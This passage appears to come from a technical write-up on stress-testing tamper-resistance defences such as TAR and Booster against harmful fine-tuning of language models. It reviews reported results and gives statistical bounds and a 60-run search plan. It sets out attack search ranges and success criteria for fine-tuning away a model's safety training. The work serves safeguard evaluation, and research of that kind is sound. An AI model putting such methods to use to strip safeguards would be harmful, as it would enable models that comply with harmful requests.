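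The limit is also hard to apply to a weak model. The published TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. A 10% loss from 18% is 1.8 points, and the standard error from the 560 questions is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily put a run on either side of the limit. TAR's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. That is a real improvement if it holds up, but it comes with an MMLU-Pro score about 27 points lower.

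The evidence is less clear for long attacks. Hossain and colleagues list up to 1,024 steps but also a single pass over 1,350 examples, which is about 85 steps at their batch size of 16. They don't explain the discrepancy.

### What tuning the defences changed

The defences might have failed because their settings were poorly chosen. To check, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them, Booster and a variant of TAR, on three models with 8 billion weights. They tuned against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They first searched for the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model, then chose the defence settings that best resisted it.

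They then searched for new attacks on the tuned models. This step is essential because a defence tuned against one fixed attack may fail against a slightly different one. Against the weaker attack, tuning lowered Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. It lowered the TAR variant's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of capability in five of the six cases.

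Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. The Booster result on Qwen3-8B could support a claim about short training runs with little harmful data, but not a broader one. The results for the TAR variant are also weaker evidence about TAR itself, because the variant's simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64.

### What the missing repeats leave uncertain

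Hossain and colleagues report no repeat runs with new seeds at the settings they selected. This matters little for their main conclusion, since a model produced by one lucky run is still harmful. But an attacker might need several runs to produce another harmful model, and the published scores don't show how many.

Repeats matter more for ranking the models. The worst score was 0.87 for the defence CRL and 0.88 for the undefended model. Another seed could easily reverse a difference that small.

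They matter most when a defence appears to work. Booster's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B means the search found no strong attack within the narrower limits. But the search may have moved away from a dangerous setting after one unlucky seed. The five shuffled runs of TAR show how this could happen. Two of the attacks that reached over 60% had looked like complete failures in the original paper.

### How much a failed search rules out

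Suppose a researcher draws settings at random, trains once at each, and every attack fails. If a fraction p of such runs would succeed, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random runs, all failures | Share that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
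| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If 40 randomly sampled fine-tuning runs all fail to defeat the safeguard, about 7% of the settings in the sampling range could still defeat it every time. Each run also uses a random seed, so the same result is compatible with 36% of settings succeeding on one seed in five. If 7.2% of runs succeed, an attacker who makes ten random runs has about an even chance of at least one success.

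As in any random search, the percentage depends on the ranges sampled. Adding many very low learning rates would produce more runs that fail to remove the safeguard, without making the safeguard any stronger.

The formula doesn't apply to 40 adaptive trials, because later trials depend on earlier results and cluster in a few regions. An adaptive search may well be better at finding a successful attack, but if it fails, only its initial random trials support such a bound. With Optuna's default of ten random trials, the bound would be 26%.

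Repeating one setting with different seeds has similar limits. If an attack succeeds on one seed in five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it fails on all five seeds tested. It takes 14 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

For a fixed number of random runs, trying new settings is more likely to find a success than repeating settings with different seeds, unless earlier results suggest where to look. If 10% of settings succeed on one seed in five and the rest never succeed, forty settings with one seed each have a 55% chance of finding a success, compared with 43% for eight settings with five seeds each. If the same 10% succeed on every seed, the chances are 99% and 57%. Repeats become worthwhile when the search has identified settings that came close to succeeding.

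### A plan for 60 runs

With 60 runs, a researcher can try 40 settings once and then repeat the four most damaging with five new seeds each. Before training, the researcher has to define the scope of the claim and what counts as a successful attack. For example, the claim might cover LoRA at rank 16 on one named dataset, with batches of 16, a constant learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and 100 to 1,000 steps. An attack might count as successful if the model complies with more than 20% of harmful requests and keeps at least 90% of its original capability score.

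The 40 search runs use learning rates and step counts drawn at random on logarithmic scales. Random draws can miss the extremes, so four of the runs could instead cover the four combinations of the lowest or highest rate with the fewest or most steps. This raises the bound from 7.2% to 8.0%, because only 36 runs are then random. Testing checkpoints during each run is also worthwhile, since an attacker can stop at any step.

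If a search run defeats the safeguard, the researcher tests that model on new questions. A second success refutes the claim that the safeguard withstands fine-tuning, and the researcher can use the remaining runs to test a narrower claim. If no run succeeds, the researcher excludes models that lost too much capability, ranks the remaining settings by compliance, and repeats the top four settings.

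| Stage | Runs | What 95% confidence allows if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random settings, one seed each | 40 | Up to 7.2% of random runs could succeed |
| Four most damaging settings, five fresh seeds each | 20 | These four could succeed on up to 14% of seeds on average |

Any one of the four settings could still succeed on up to 45% of seeds, because it has only five fresh runs.

Using all 60 runs on new settings would lower the overall bound to 4.9%, so the repeats need to be justified. Suppose 5% of settings succeed on one seed in five. Sixty single runs would find a success 45% of the time. The two-stage plan would find one about 78% of the time if these settings also show unusually high compliance on the seeds where they fail. If their failed runs look like any others, the repeats go to the wrong settings and the chance falls to about 40%.

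In tests of TAR, Qi and colleagues found that the training loss jumped early in some of the less reliable attacks, which suggests that the safeguard was disrupting training. A researcher could therefore use one of the four groups of repeats on a setting with unstable training, even if its compliance score was low, rather than repeating only visible near misses.

When attacks succeed only at high learning rates, a researcher can lower the claim's limit to just below the first success. This narrower claim needs new runs with fresh seeds near the new limit before it is published. The earlier runs can't fully support it because the researcher chose the limit after seeing them, and fewer of them fall within it. Lowering the limit from 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, for example, would keep about 30 of the 40 random runs.

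If all 60 attacks fail, the researcher can report that none of them raised compliance above 20% while keeping 90% of the model's capability, across 100 to 1,000 steps and learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The researcher can also state with 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of random runs within those ranges would succeed, but not that the safeguard survives every such run. The result doesn't cover full fine-tuning, other datasets, other schedules or longer training, all of which an attacker could try.
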